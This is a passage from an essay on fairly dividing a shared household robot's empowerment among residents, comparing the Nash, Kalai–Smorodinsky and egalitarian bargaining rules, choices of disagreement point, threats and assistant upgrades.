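The product of bits now selects policy 1, under which Ben can choose a mug and nothing else. Seven mugs would have been enough for this switch. The mugs make Ben look well off, so under policy 2 the weight on a small gain for him falls from 1/2 to 1/5, below Ana's 1/4. Maximin switches from policy 3 to policy 2. The sum still selects policy 1, because the mugs add 3 bits to every total.

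Scale invariance gives no protection here. We would need shift invariance, which means that the choice stays the same when we add a constant to one person's scores. A product of gains has this property if the disagreement point moves with the scores. Kıbrıs's definition of scale invariance in bargaining covers both rescaling and shifting, but the change must also apply to the disagreement score. If Ben has 3 more bits at the disagreement point too, his gains are the same as they were without the mugs, and policy 2 wins again.

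This repair works only if the disagreement point comes from a situation in which Ben could also choose his mug, and if the designer scores that situation with the same model. It fails if the designer simply sets everyone's disagreement score to zero. It also fails if the reference is a state where Ben can do nothing at all, as Nakamura and Kaneko's worst-state origin would suggest. In both cases Ben's disagreement score is zero, so the freedom to choose a mug counts as a gain of 3 bits.

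Moulin uses the problem of where to put a shared facility on a street to show how much can depend on the choice of zero. Each resident wants the facility close, so the natural score is minus the distance. The product cannot handle negative scores, so it needs a different zero. We could give a resident zero when the facility is a full street's length away, or when it is as far from their home as the street allows. Suppose one person lives at one end of the street and another lives halfway along. With the first zero, the product is largest when the facility is a quarter of the way along from the first person's home. With the second, it is largest when the facility is at the second person's home. The sum ranks all locations the same way with either zero.

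Moulin also observes that under the Nash product or maximin, a person always benefits from having their own zero raised, which makes their scores look lower. Ben would therefore do better if the model left out his mugs, while Ana would do better if it kept them. Whoever decides what the model records about each resident can favour one of them without changing the bargaining rule.

Heitzig and Potham raise a related concern about their own measure of power: a list of possible goals is open to mistakes and manipulation because some goals come in many more variations than others. One remedy they consider is to treat every state in the assistant's world model as a possible goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. But Ben's mugs would still count if the world model recorded them. Heitzig and Potham's rule for combining people's power is designed to keep its ranking when everyone loses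 the same number of bits through delay, but that condition does not cover a bonus that only one person receives.

Uneven detail is worse than the eightfold case because it can distort a person's own score before the scores are combined. Suppose the robot can leave Ben a choice between his bedroom and the kitchen, or among his bedroom, the bathroom and the balcony. The second gives him three options instead of two. But if the model distinguishes eight mugs that he can pick up only in the kitchen, the first gives him nine options and the second still gives him three. The first would then count as better for Ben under the sum, the product and maximin, and no adjustment to his disagreement score would reverse that.

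### Does scale invariance discard too much?

Scale invariance can also discard differences that bits record correctly. Suppose the robot divides its day between Ana and Ben. A whole day's work would raise Ana's empowerment by 10 bits above the disagreement point or Ben's by 0.1, and each person's gain is proportional to the time they get. The product of gains is largest when each gets half the day. Ana then gives up 5 bits, which leaves her with one thirty-second of the options she could have had, so that Ben can gain 0.05 bits, or about 3.5 per cent more options. The split would be the same if a whole day's work raised Ben's empowerment by only a millionth of a bit.

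The sum gives Ana the whole day. Maximin gives Ben 99 per cent of the day, an even larger sacrifice than the product makes, and each person then gains about 0.1 bits. Maximin is therefore more extreme than the product here, but the product is the rule whose split does not depend on how much each person could gain. The objection depends on measuring from a disagreement point at the bottom of each person's range. If both have 4 bits without help and we multiply their total bits instead of their gains, the product is largest when the robot works for Ana all day.

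A defender of the product can reply that a bit of control need not matter equally to everyone. Empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome equally. Ana's 10 bits could be a choice among 1,024 colours for her bedroom lights, while Ben's 0.1 bits could be slightly better odds of reaching the bathroom in time. If a bit is worth one unknown amount to Ana and another to Ben, those amounts don't affect which option has the largest product of gains. On this view, scale invariance is useful because a designer doesn't have to guess how much Ana's bits matter relative to Ben's.

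In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) base part of their case for Nash welfare on a similar doubt. They study how to share public resources such as priority lanes on a motorway, where drivers differ in how urgently they need to arrive. They argue that defining a fair and efficient allocation first requires considering whether one driver's urgency is comparable with another's. The same question applies to the worth of Ana's and Ben's options, even though the options themselves are easy to count.

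The reply is persuasive when the designer knows little about what people's options mean to them, but it depends on the value of control being proportional to bits. If Ben's first two bits let him leave his room and call for help, and later bits add little, then no constant factor converts his bits into their value to him. The Nash product cancels only constant factors, so it does not correct this error.

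Using the product also still involves comparing people. A designer who knows that control matters more to Ben cannot express this by doubling his scores, because the factor cancels when options are compared. By Weymark and Tsui's theorem, the designer can adjust only the exponents, which Kıbrıs interprets as bargaining power. With an exponent of 2 for Ben's gain and 1 for Ana's, Ben would get two thirds of the robot's day, however little he could gain from it. Equal exponents give the same weight to a given percentage increase in either person's gain, and the designer has to justify that choice on grounds other than scale invariance.

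## What should count as each person's position if there is no agreement?

The Nash bargaining solution multiplies people's gains, so it needs a starting point to measure them from, called the disagreement point. In the three-policy example, moving that point can change which policy the robot should follow, even though the policies stay the same. In the table, each person's fallback is their score at the disagreement point. The solution excludes any policy that leaves someone below their fallback.

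| Fallbacks in bits (Ana, Ben) | Policy 1 (7, 0) | Policy 2 (4, 2) | Policy 3 (2.32, 2.32) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 8 | 5.39 | Policy 2 |
| 0, 2 | Ben loses | 0 | 0.75 | Policy 3 |
| 3, 0 | 0 | 2 | Ana loses | Policy 2 |

If Ben would have 2 bits without an agreement, policy 2 gives him no gain, so its product is zero. Policy 3 then has the higher product, although it removes 11 of Ana's 16 options to give Ben a fifth option. If Ana's fallback is zero, the choice switches from policy 2 to policy 3 once Ben's fallback exceeds about 1.55 bits, or just under three options.

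If Ana's fallback is 3 bits, we still choose policy 2, but the fallback also protects the advantage she already has. Suppose policy 3 gave each person 3 bits. It would beat policy 2 if we measured gains from zero. But when we measure from (3, 0), policy 3 gives Ana no gain, so policy 2 wins.

The product of option counts can also pick a different policy if we measure gains from one option instead of none, since a person with no control still has one option. Subtracting 1 from each count gives products of 0, 45 and 16, so the rule picks policy 2 instead of policy 1. It also no longer ranks outcomes as the sum of bits does, because it treats going from 2 options to 4 as the same gain as going from 100 to 102, while the sum of bits treats it as the same gain as going from 100 to 200.

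To see how much a fallback is worth, suppose the robot can divide 10 bits between Ana and Ben in any way it likes. Their two gains add up to 10 minus both fallbacks, and two numbers with a fixed total have the largest product when they are equal. Each person therefore gets their fallback plus half of what remains, and Ana's share is

(10 + Ana's fallback − Ben's fallback) / 2.

Ana gains half a bit if her fallback rises by one bit. She gains just as much if Ben's fallback drops by one bit, which is why threats matter so much in bargaining theory.

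### Zero, today, or a flat without the robot

Zero control is the simplest candidate because it requires no measurement. Everyone's fallback is 0 bits, so the rule becomes the product of people's bits. This gives no advantage to whoever occupies the most space when the robot arrives. But the residents would not lose all control if they failed to agree, so the rule can count a loss as a gain. If Ana has 5 bits before the robot arrives and policy 2 leaves her with 4, the rule counts this as a gain of 4 bits, although she has lost 1 bit and so has a good reason to unplug the robot.

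Using today's control prevents this. The designer computes each person's empowerment just before the robot starts work and uses the results as fallbacks. Similarly, in Kıbrıs's tariff negotiation, the candidate country keeps its existing tariff if the talks fail. Using current control as the fallback favours people who already have a lot of it. The date of measurement matters too. If the designer measures empowerment while Cleo's leg is broken, her fallback is zero. And if the robot recalculates every month, each month's result becomes the next month's fallback. Once no change can raise one resident's empowerment without lowering another's, every proposal fails, however unequal the residents are.

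A third candidate is the control each person would have without the assistant, which a designer could estimate by simulating the flat with the robot removed. This ensures that nobody is worse off for having the robot, and most people would probably insist on at least that from a shared machine. But it favours people who manage well alone. Ana can lift boxes herself and Ben can't, so she has the higher fallback and gets the larger share, although he needs the robot more.

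On the first day, this fallback of having no robot is the same as today's control, but the two diverge as people adapt. Suppose Ben stopped paying for a home help when the robot arrived. A simulation that deletes the robot now leaves him without help, while one that replays the past year without the robot requires a guess about whether he would have kept the home help. Kıbrıs also points out that in bargaining theory each person can bring about the disagreement outcome alone by refusing to agree, so for the robot's absence to play that role, each resident would need to be able to switch the robot off.

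### An assistant that acts at random

Yang and colleagues measure bystander disempowerment against a reference assistant, such as one that chooses its actions uniformly at random. We could use each person's empowerment under that same assistant as their fallback. A Nash bargain would then never disempower either of the people it serves, in Yang and colleagues' sense, as long as we measure empowerment the same way throughout.

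A random assistant is easy to simulate and favours no one. In one illustration, Yang and colleagues label this reference "no assistance", but in a flat a random robot could be much worse than no robot, because it pushes boxes into doorways and makes the results of people's own actions less predictable. A more powerful robot can do more damage by acting randomly, which lowers everyone's fallback and makes almost any policy look like a gain.

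The result also depends on how the designer writes the list of actions. If most of the robot's actions are gestures that move nothing, a robot that picks actions at random will mostly move nothing, and people's fallbacks will be close to what they would have without the robot. If the list has five ways to push a box towards Ben's door and one way to push it towards Ana's, Ben has the lower fallback.

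### A lottery over who commands the robot

The residents could also draw lots for command of the robot. If Ana would choose policy 1 and Ben its mirror image, each expects 3.5 bits before the draw, as in the earlier coin toss between those policies. The draw treats them equally here, but in general it favours whoever could gain most from sole command. If Ben could gain only 3 bits from commanding the robot, his fallback would be 1.5 bits, while Ana's would still be 3.5.

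With fallbacks of 3.5 bits each, none of the three policies is acceptable to both residents. Policy 2 gives Ben only 2 bits, and policy 3 gives each person 2.32. An equal split of control would have to give each of them at least 12 options to beat the lottery. Ana and Ben would therefore keep the lottery, even though it always leaves one of them with no control.

A similar problem arose when Nash bargaining was tried in a "moral parliament", a tool that divides a budget among competing ethical worldviews. Its builders first set each worldview's default at what it could achieve by spending its own share of the budget. Each worldview often had options that suited it well, so all of them preferred the default to any compromise. Setting the default at a neutral zero produced compromises, but many worldviews would rather have had their own share. One of the builders concluded that the results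 were very sensitive to the default, that genuine bargains could be rare under plausible defaults, and that anyone content with the default had disproportionate power. This was an impression from using the tool, not a published test, but it is consistent with the arithmetic of the flat.

### When people can threaten each other

The fallbacks so far have not depended on how the residents would treat each other if they failed to agree. Esteban and Sakovics describe the disagreement point in standard theory as the outcome of some presumably wasteful interaction that follows a failure to agree. To compute it, we would look for an equilibrium of the game in which everyone pursues their own interests. This fallback is more realistic than zero control, but it favors people who are stronger or faster, even when nobody means any harm. If Ana usually reaches the robot first and would end up with 6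 bits to Ben's 2 without an agreement, she gets 7 of the 10 bits with one.

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's bargaining theory to situations in which people can make threats. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) describes his model as a game with two stages. First, each person independently chooses a threat. The payoffs that would result if both carried out their threats become the disagreement point. In the second stage, the two receive the Nash bargaining solution measured from that point. Each person therefore chooses a threat for its effect on the final agreement, even if it would be unpleasant to carry out.

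Suppose Ana and Ben each have 3 bits if they fail to agree and leave each other alone. Ana could chain her cargo bicycle across Ben's door. Ben would then lose 2 bits, and Ana would lose half a bit because she could no longer ride it. The table shows how they would divide 10 bits under three ways of setting the fallbacks.

| How we set the fallbacks | Fallbacks (Ana, Ben) | Shares (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
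| Each does what is best for themselves | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| Nash's variable threats | 2.5, 1 | 5.75, 4.25 |
| Each person's guaranteed minimum | 3, 1 | 6, 4 |

The threat gets Ana three quarters of a bit, and she never has to move the bicycle. It works because carrying it out would hurt Ben more than her. Ben can restore the equal split by buying his own bicycle and making the same threat, which would give each of them a fallback of half a bit. The money spent on the second bicycle would only return them to where they began.

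The guaranteed minimum is the most control a person can secure however badly the others behave. An agreement measured from it never leaves anyone with less than they could secure alone, and because the minimum is usually low, many agreements remain possible. In this example, it gives Ana even more advantage from her bicycle than Nash's model does, because Ben's minimum assumes that Ana blocks his door, while Ana's leaves out what she would lose by blocking it. It can also be unrealistic to assume that everyone else acts together to do their worst. If those others include a robot that can box anyone into a corner, everybody's minimum is close to zero, which is nearly the same as using zero control as each person's position.

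Nash's model assumes that people would carry out their threats. But once the talks have failed, Ana would gain nothing and lose half a bit by blocking Ben's door, so Ben might not believe her. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce find that enforcement is much less of a problem in repeated games than in Nash's one-off setting. In their model, two people bargain over many rounds, collect payoffs while they wait, and can sign binding contracts. There is a small chance that either is a stubborn type who follows a fixed plan. As that chance approaches zero, each person can secure almost exactly the payoff from Nash's threat model by demanding that share every round and carrying out their threat until the other gives in. Residents who argue over the robot week after week are closer to the repeated case, so threats may be a real concern for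 them.

### Fallbacks that reward threats less

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, looks for a solution to this problem. It starts from the CoCo value, a rule for people who can pay each other. The rule maximises their total score, then divides it according to how they would fare in a contest where each side tries to maximise its own score minus the other's. Ana maximises the same quantity when she picks a threat in the 10-bit example. Diffractor warns that the rule encourages everyone to invent nastier ways of hurting each other, for use only in negotiations. With two people, being able to threaten an action that costs you nothing and that your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid earns you $500.

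Diffractor traces the problem to the axiom that gaining more possible actions should never leave you with less. The game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other, shows why one might reject it. If your car has no steering wheel through no fault of your own, any sensible opponent swerves and you do well. If you then gain the ability to swerve, your opponent can demand that you do so some of the time, leaving you with less. Similarly, one might compensate a neighbour who could not help blocking the door, but not one who chose to block it to be paid.

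The proposed remedy is to use fallbacks that people would want to carry out. Each person's fallback strategy must be their best response to the other's if the talks fail, regardless of its effect on the bargain. Ana would then leave her bicycle where it is, and the two would split the 10 bits equally, as in the first row of the table.

Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria to Nash equilibria as the fallback. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each person, and nobody does better by ignoring their recommendation. A computer can find a correlated equilibrium in a reasonable time, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium is hard in general. Any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, so the possible fallbacks form a convex set.

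Diffractor points to two open problems. The first is that there are usually many correlated equilibria, and the proposal has no rule for choosing one. In the flat, if neither Ana nor Ben wants a fight, letting Ana have the robot could be one equilibrium and letting Ben have it another. Choosing between them means deciding who gets more control, which is what the bargaining rule was supposed to decide. The second is how to extend the idea to more than two people, because what a group can achieve depends on whether everyone else is cooperating, fighting or forming groups of their own.

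One commenter on the post also objected that people who can choose any policy in advance can commit to carrying out a threat, and that they benefit from doing so if it improves the agreement they reach. On that view, the rule cannot ignore the threat as an absurd hypothetical. The commenter added, while calling it a weak argument, that the proposal gives people an extra reason to change their preferences before bargaining. If Ana came to enjoy seeing her bicycle outside Ben's door, chaining it there would be her sincere best response and would lower his fallback.

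The commenter also suggested that the disagreement point should reflect what really happens when bargaining breaks down. We rarely observe this because successful agreements prevent it, so the commenter proposed assuming that agreement sometimes fails and learning from those occasions. A household robot could collect evidence on days when it is out of order or the residents have overruled it. But those days might be unusual, and residents who knew the robot was recording them could behave badly on purpose.

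### Rights as a floor

A designer might prefer to base fallbacks on what people are entitled to rather than on what they could seize. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed such a condition, often called his proviso, which says that people may not bring to the bargaining table advantages they gained by making others worse off. If Ana has more room only because she piled her boxes in Ben's passage, we would compute both fallbacks with the boxes gone. But in a shared flat almost any use of space leaves somebody else with less, so applying the proviso requires first deciding which uses count as taking something from Ben and which Ana is entitled to make.

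Even when people agree on what the rights are, there are two ways to build them into the rule, and they can select different policies. Suppose each resident has a right to 2 bits, which is enough to choose among four outcomes. If we make (2, 2) the disagreement point, policy 2 gives Ben no gain and policy 3 wins with a product of about 0.1. If we keep zero as the disagreement point and exclude any policy that leaves somebody below 2 bits, this rules out policy 1, and policy 2 wins with a product of 8.

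*Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) studies this difference for groups that could leave together, as Ben and Cleo might if they could share a second robot. Its axioms are close to Nash's, with a new one for groups. The resulting rule still subtracts each individual's disagreement score, but it treats what groups could get on their own as a constraint. A group can block an agreement if it could give all its members more by leaving. This threat affects the outcome only when it is binding, whereas a change in someone's disagreement score affects the outcome even if everyone is far above their own disagreement score.

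Extending this treatment to one person's rights goes beyond their theorem, but a similar argument exists for individuals. Vohra and Ray quote a 1989 experimental paper by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, who argued that a threat to leave is credible only if the person would do better by leaving than by staying. Suppose Ana could have 4 bits elsewhere. Subtracting this outside option gives her 7 of the 10 bits, while treating it as a constraint leaves the split at 5 each, since she has no reason to give up 5 bits for 4. If she could have 6 bits elsewhere, subtracting would give her 8 and the constraint would give her 6.

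Treating rights as a floor makes the outcome less sensitive to their exact level, because a small change in that level affects the outcome only when somebody is at the floor. The designer still needs a zero point for measuring each person's gains, and zero control is the natural choice when the floor protects people from serious losses.

### People who are already below the point

Bargaining theory normally assumes that some feasible outcome is better for everyone than disagreement. This assumption can fail in a real flat. Suppose each resident's fallback is what they had yesterday, 4 bits for Ana and 2 for Ben, and overnight a burst pipe closed the bathroom and the balcony. The robot now has only 4 bits to divide, so no policy can return both residents to their fallbacks, and the Nash bargaining solution is undefined.

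The designer could lower the fallbacks until they are feasible, but could do this in more than one way. Taking 1 bit from each leaves Ana with 3 bits and Ben with 1, while cutting each by a third leaves them with 2.67 and 1.33. Bargaining from the original fallbacks can't settle which is fairer, because the disagreement is about how to share a loss.

A floor of rights has the same problem if the robot cannot raise everyone to it. Suppose everyone has a right to 1 bit, but the robot can give Cleo at most half a bit while she is in bed. Every policy then violates the floor, so the rule gives no guidance about Ana and Ben either. The robot could first bring Cleo as close to the floor as possible and then maximise the product for the other two, but then even a trivial improvement for her would outweigh any loss to them above their own floors. A designer who finds this too strict would have to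 decide how much of a shortfall to accept.

The Nash product can also disadvantage people with low fallbacks when everyone is above the disagreement point. Suppose Ana and Ben both end up with 4 bits of empowerment, but Ana's fallback was 3 and Ben's was 1. Ana has gained 1 bit and Ben has gained 3, so the product gives a small further gain for Ana three times as much weight as an equal gain for Ben. It favours Ana because her fallback was higher, even though they now have equal empowerment.

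### Raising one's fallback before the robot arrives

If residents know that the designer will use their current control as the fallback, they have a reason to change how much control each of them has before it is measured. Ana could learn to open the stiff balcony door to give herself another place to go. She could also obstruct Ben's passage with furniture. The formula for dividing 10 bits rewards both. It would be reasonable to reward only the first, but the designer can't tell from the two fallbacks how they came about.

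Using a flat without the robot as the disagreement point has the same weakness, since the furniture would still be there in the simulation. A random assistant is only partly vulnerable, because it might move the furniture. Ana cannot change a fallback of zero control, and this tactic also doesn't work against a fixed floor of rights used as a constraint.

A designer who still wants to use today's control could take the measurements before announcing the robot, or average them over the previous year. Averaging would also reduce the effect of Cleo's broken leg. But it would give the wrong fallback to someone whose circumstances have permanently changed, such as a resident who started using a wheelchair a month ago.

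### How the United Nations chose its zeros

International statistics offer a practical precedent for choosing a zero. The United Nations Development Programme's (UNDP) Human Development Index is the geometric mean of a country's scores for health, education and income. The Inequality-adjusted Human Development Index lowers each country's score according to how unequally its people share these goods, which it measures by comparing the geometric mean across people with the ordinary average.

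The index puts its three dimensions on a common scale by subtracting a minimum from each indicator and dividing by the difference between a maximum and that minimum. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) describe the minimums as "natural zeros" and give a reason for each. The minimum for life expectancy is 20 years, because no country in the 20th century had a lower figure. The minimum for schooling is zero, because societies can subsist without formal education. The minimum for income is $100 per person, because official data in very poor economies miss a lot of subsistence and non-market production.

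These choices matter in the same way as a disagreement point. If two countries have life expectancies of 60 and 80 years, the second country's health score is 1.5 times the first's with a minimum of 20, but 1.33 times with a minimum of zero. Alkire and Foster (2010) explain in *Designing the Inequality-Adjusted Human Development Index (IHDI)* that the upper limit does not affect the ranking of countries, because the geometric mean is scale invariant. They consider the choice of lower limit crucial, and argue that it should correspond to having no capability at all in that dimension. Zero control is the closest match to this among the candidates for the flat.

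Many people have never been to school, and even one zero makes a geometric mean zero, so UNDP adds one year to everyone's schooling when it measures inequality. This is like adding a constant to everyone's bits, and the size of the constant again matters. Take a country of two people, one with no schooling and one with 8 years. Adding a year to both gives an inequality-adjusted average of 2.4 years, while adding a tenth of a year gives only 0.9. A second country, whose two people have 1 and 3 years, scores about 1.9 with the larger constant and 1.8 with the smaller, so the first country ranks higher only with the larger constant.

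Alkire and Foster report that such replacements changed the rankings of real countries. They recommend testing how much the results depend on the replacement, but suggest that the final choice may have to rest on a judgement about what the zero should mean. The designer of a shared assistant could do the same by publishing the disagreement point with the reasons for it, and showing the residents which policies would win under other disagreement points.

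## Would another bargaining rule divide control better?

Once a designer has chosen everyone's fallback, the Nash product is one way to divide the gains. The two main alternatives equalize people's gains in different ways. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could have gained, and the egalitarian rule gives everyone the same gain in bits. Theorists devised all three rules for utility.

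### Equal fractions or equal bits

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique rule for two people. Write E for a person's bits under some policy, d for their fallback and b for the most bits they could have under any policy that leaves nobody below their fallback. The rule picks the feasible outcome where the smallest of the fractions

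(E − d) / (b − d)

is as large as possible. When the robot can mix its policies freely, this makes the two fractions equal.

The egalitarian rule, which Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, maximizes the smallest gain, E − d. When the fallbacks are zero, it is the maximin rule. Kalai's more general proportional rule fixes some other ratio between the gains, such as two bits for Ben for every bit for Ana. A designer who thinks control matters more to Ben can set the ratio in his favor.

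In the three-policy example with fallbacks of zero, Ana can have at most 7 bits and Ben at most 2.32. Policy 1 gives Ana 100 per cent of her maximum and Ben 0 per cent of his, policy 2 gives them 57 and 86 per cent, and policy 3 gives them 33 and 100 per cent. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule therefore picks policy 2, as the Nash rule does, while the egalitarian rule picks policy 3.

The egalitarian rule requires a bit of empowerment for Ana to be comparable with a bit for Ben. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule doesn't, because it is scale invariant, but the designer must work out how much the robot could empower each person if it served only them. That means solving an extra planning problem for every resident.

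The result also depends on which policies count when finding each person's maximum. The definition above excludes policies that push anyone below their fallback, but Kıbrıs mentions a variant that includes them. If Ben's fallback is 1 bit, policy 1 leaves him below it, so Ana's maximum is 4 bits under the usual definition and 7 under the variant. The variant gives Ana a larger share because the robot could help her by trapping Ben, which seems a poor reason to favor her.

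Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky often give the same result. When the robot divides its day and each person's gain is proportional to their hours, we can rescale both maximum gains to 1. The problem is then symmetric, so both rules give each person half the day. Kalai–Smorodinsky is therefore open to the same objection as Nash when a day's work would bring Ana 10 bits and Ben a tenth of a bit.

### When the assistant improves

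The rules can choose different plans when gains do not trade off at a constant rate, and this matters for an assistant whose abilities grow. Suppose the robot can give Ana 1 bit above her fallback and Ben nothing, or the reverse, or 0.75 bits to each. It can also mix these plans or do less. Its feasible set is the convex hull of (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), meaning those four points and everything between them. All three rules choose (0.75, 0.75).

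An upgrade lets the robot give Ana 1 bit and Ben 0.7 at the same time, so the feasible set becomes the hull of (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.7) and (0, 1). The robot can still do everything it could before, and for any gain to Ana above zero, it can now give Ben more than before. For example, if Ana gets 0.75 bits, the most Ben can get rises from 0.75 to 0.775.

The Nash rule nevertheless moves to (1, 0.7), and Ben loses 0.05 bits. Ana's gain rises by a third while his falls by 7 per cent, so the product rises from 0.56 to 0.7. Because each person's maximum gain is still 1 bit, Kalai–Smorodinsky and the egalitarian rule both select the highest point where the two gains are equal. On the new frontier Ben's gain is 1 minus 0.3 times Ana's, so that point is 1/1.3, or about 0.77 bits each.

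The Nash outcome is defensible here, because Ana gains five times what Ben loses and the sum of bits would favour the same policy. But Ben's loss can be larger. If the old robot could give Ana half a bit and Ben a whole one, and the upgrade adds the option of 1 bit for Ana and two thirds of a bit for Ben, the Nash rule picks the new option and Ben loses a third of his gain. Nash's proof limits how large such a loss can be. After rescaling, both people gain 1 at the solution and no feasible pair of gains adds up to more than 2, so neither person can end up with less than half of the most they could have gained.

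Even a small loss gives Ben a reason to refuse an upgrade that could have helped them both. If the robot gets a new version every few months, he has to ask each time whether its new abilities will leave him worse off. *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments* (Chen and Maskin, 1999) makes a similar point about people who could damage each other's means of production. If improvements never hurt anyone, nobody has a motive for sabotage.

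Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's fourth condition with individual monotonicity, which deals with upgrades like this one. If the feasible set grows and the other person's maximum gain stays the same, you must not lose. To see why this leads to their rule, we can rescale both maximum gains to 1 and call the best equal point (k, k). The hull of (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (k, k) is symmetric, so a symmetric and Pareto optimal rule must pick (k, k) there. The real feasible set contains that hull and has the same maximum gains, so neither person may get less than k in it. No other feasible point gives both of them at least k, so the rule must pick (k, k) in the real set too.

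The guarantee fails when an upgrade increases what the robot could do for one person alone. Suppose the old robot can give each resident 1 bit without conflict, and the new one can also give Ana 2 bits if Ben gains nothing.

| What the robot can do | Nash (Ana, Ben) | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first upgrade | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| After it | 1, 0.7 | 0.77, 0.77 | 0.77, 0.77 |
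| Before the second upgrade | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| After it | 1, 1 | 1.33, 0.67 | 1, 1 |

Here Ben loses a third of a bit under Kalai–Smorodinsky, because Ana's maximum has doubled. I expect such upgrades to be common, since a more capable assistant can usually do more for a person it serves exclusively. Kalai–Smorodinsky's advantage over Nash is therefore smaller than the textbook example suggests.

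Only the egalitarian rule ensures that neither person ever loses when the feasible set grows and the fallbacks stay the same. Kıbrıs calls this property strong monotonicity, and the egalitarian rule is the only one that combines it with symmetry, shift invariance and a weak form of Pareto optimality. Strong monotonicity here concerns what the robot can do for the residents. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* rejects a different axiom, which concerns a person's own actions, including new ways to hurt others.

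The weak form rules out an outcome only if everybody could do better, so it allows waste. If the robot can give Ana 3 bits and Ben 1, the egalitarian rule stops at 1 bit each, even though Ana's other 2 bits would take nothing from Ben. Few households would accept that. Maximising the smaller gain first and then the larger one avoids this waste and gives (3, 1). But if an upgrade makes (2, 2) possible, the revised rule gives (2, 2) instead, and Ana loses a bit.

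No bargaining rule can both avoid waste and ensure that upgrading the robot never leaves anybody worse off. Suppose one robot can give Ana up to 3 bits and Ben up to 1, and another can give Ana up to 1 and Ben up to 3. A rule that wastes nothing picks (3, 1) for the first robot and (1, 3) for the second. A better robot can do whatever either of them can, or any mixture. For nobody to lose by switching to it from either robot, both residents would have to get 3 bits, which it cannot provide.

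Each person's control just before an upgrade could serve as their new fallback. After the first upgrade in the table, the Nash rule would then give about (0.79, 0.76), and both people would gain. But the division would depend on which robot the household had first. A household that started with the robot that favoured Ana would stay at (3, 1) after switching to the better one, while a household that started with the other robot would stay at (1, 3).

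### Dividing the robot's hours

Of these results, Chen and Maskin's model is the closest to the case of an assistant that improves. Two people divide a fixed stock of inputs, and each uses their own technology to turn their share into something they value. In the flat, the input could be the robot's hours, and the technology would determine how many bits an hour brings each person. Their theorem covers rules that can depend on the hours themselves, whereas rules in Nash's theory depend only on the resulting scores. It shows that only the egalitarian rule is Pareto optimal, gives equal utility to people with identical utility functions, and leaves no one worse off when technology improves.

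Under the model's assumptions, giving one person more always leaves the other with less, so the waste in the last example doesn't arise. Another assumption is that Ana's hours with the robot don't affect what Ben can do with his, which is false when the robot moves boxes from one passage into the other. Chen and Maskin leave open whether the theorem extends to more than two people, and note that their axioms are incompatible with scale invariance.

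Their paper also highlights a simpler rule, which gives each person half the hours. This treats identical people equally, and nobody loses when the robot improves. It fails only on efficiency. For instance, if a job takes a full day and half a day achieves nothing, both people would do better to toss a coin for the whole day. If each extra hour brings less than the one before, equal hours meet all three requirements. A household could then follow the rule without measuring anybody's empowerment, though Ben might gain much less from his half than Ana does from hers.

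### Should options nobody takes affect the division?

Rachmilevitch states in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that, among rules that are symmetric, scale invariant and at least weakly Pareto optimal, only Nash's satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's is monotonic. Among these rules, choosing their kind of monotonicity therefore means letting unused options influence the outcome.

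Empowerment counts options that people never use, such as Ana's balcony on a day when she stays in, but this does not make independence easy to give up. Ana could use the balcony under a policy the robot has adopted. Independence concerns policies the robot does not adopt, and those give nobody any control.

Suppose the robot can divide 2 bits of empowerment between Ana and Ben however it likes. Every rule so far gives them 1 bit each. Now suppose the robot can raise Ben's empowerment by at most 1 bit. The equal split is still available, so the Nash rule keeps it. Kalai–Smorodinsky instead gives Ana 1.33 bits and Ben 0.67, two thirds of each person's maximum.

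The argument for moving away from the equal split is that it gives Ben everything the robot could do for him, while Ana gives up half of what it could do for her. If fairness means that people should make similar concessions, the discarded policies matter because they show how much each person concedes.

I find this less convincing for control than for money. Ben's maximum may be low because he uses a wheelchair and most of what the robot could do in the flat wouldn't help him. Kalai–Smorodinsky then gives him less because he is harder to help. Ana can also raise her own maximum by buying the robot an attachment that only she can use, and so get a larger share of its ordinary work. I also worry about errors, because each maximum comes from simulating an extreme policy that nobody will ever observe. Such a policy affects the Nash rule's choice only if it, or some mixture that includes it,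 has a larger product than the outcome the rule would otherwise pick.

Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, also interpret independence as a form of solidarity. When the available options change, people's gains should not move in opposite directions. Suppose Ana and Ben have settled on Kalai–Smorodinsky's 1.33 and 0.67 bits, and the robot then loses the ability to give Ana more than 1.33. Their agreement is still possible, but the rule now picks 1.14 and 0.86. Ana loses and Ben gains because options that neither was using have disappeared.

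### Without lotteries, and with more people

Independence favours the Nash rule only if the feasible set is convex. That assumption may fail for empowerment if people don't learn the result of a coin toss. Without convexity, independence can lead to the egalitarian rule instead.

Suppose (r, r) is the best equal point in a feasible set for Ana and Ben. We can add the set's mirror image, with the two people's scores exchanged. The combined set is symmetric, and it still contains no point that is better than (r, r) for both. If we require equal scores in every symmetric problem, the rule must pick (r, r) in the combined set, and by independence it must pick (r, r) in the original set too. This argument doesn't apply to Nash's theorem because his conditions cover only convex sets, and the combined set is usually not convex. A defender of the product could reject the demand for equal scores and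 let the rule return both (4, 1) and (1, 4) in a symmetric problem if those have the largest product, but would then need another way to choose between them.

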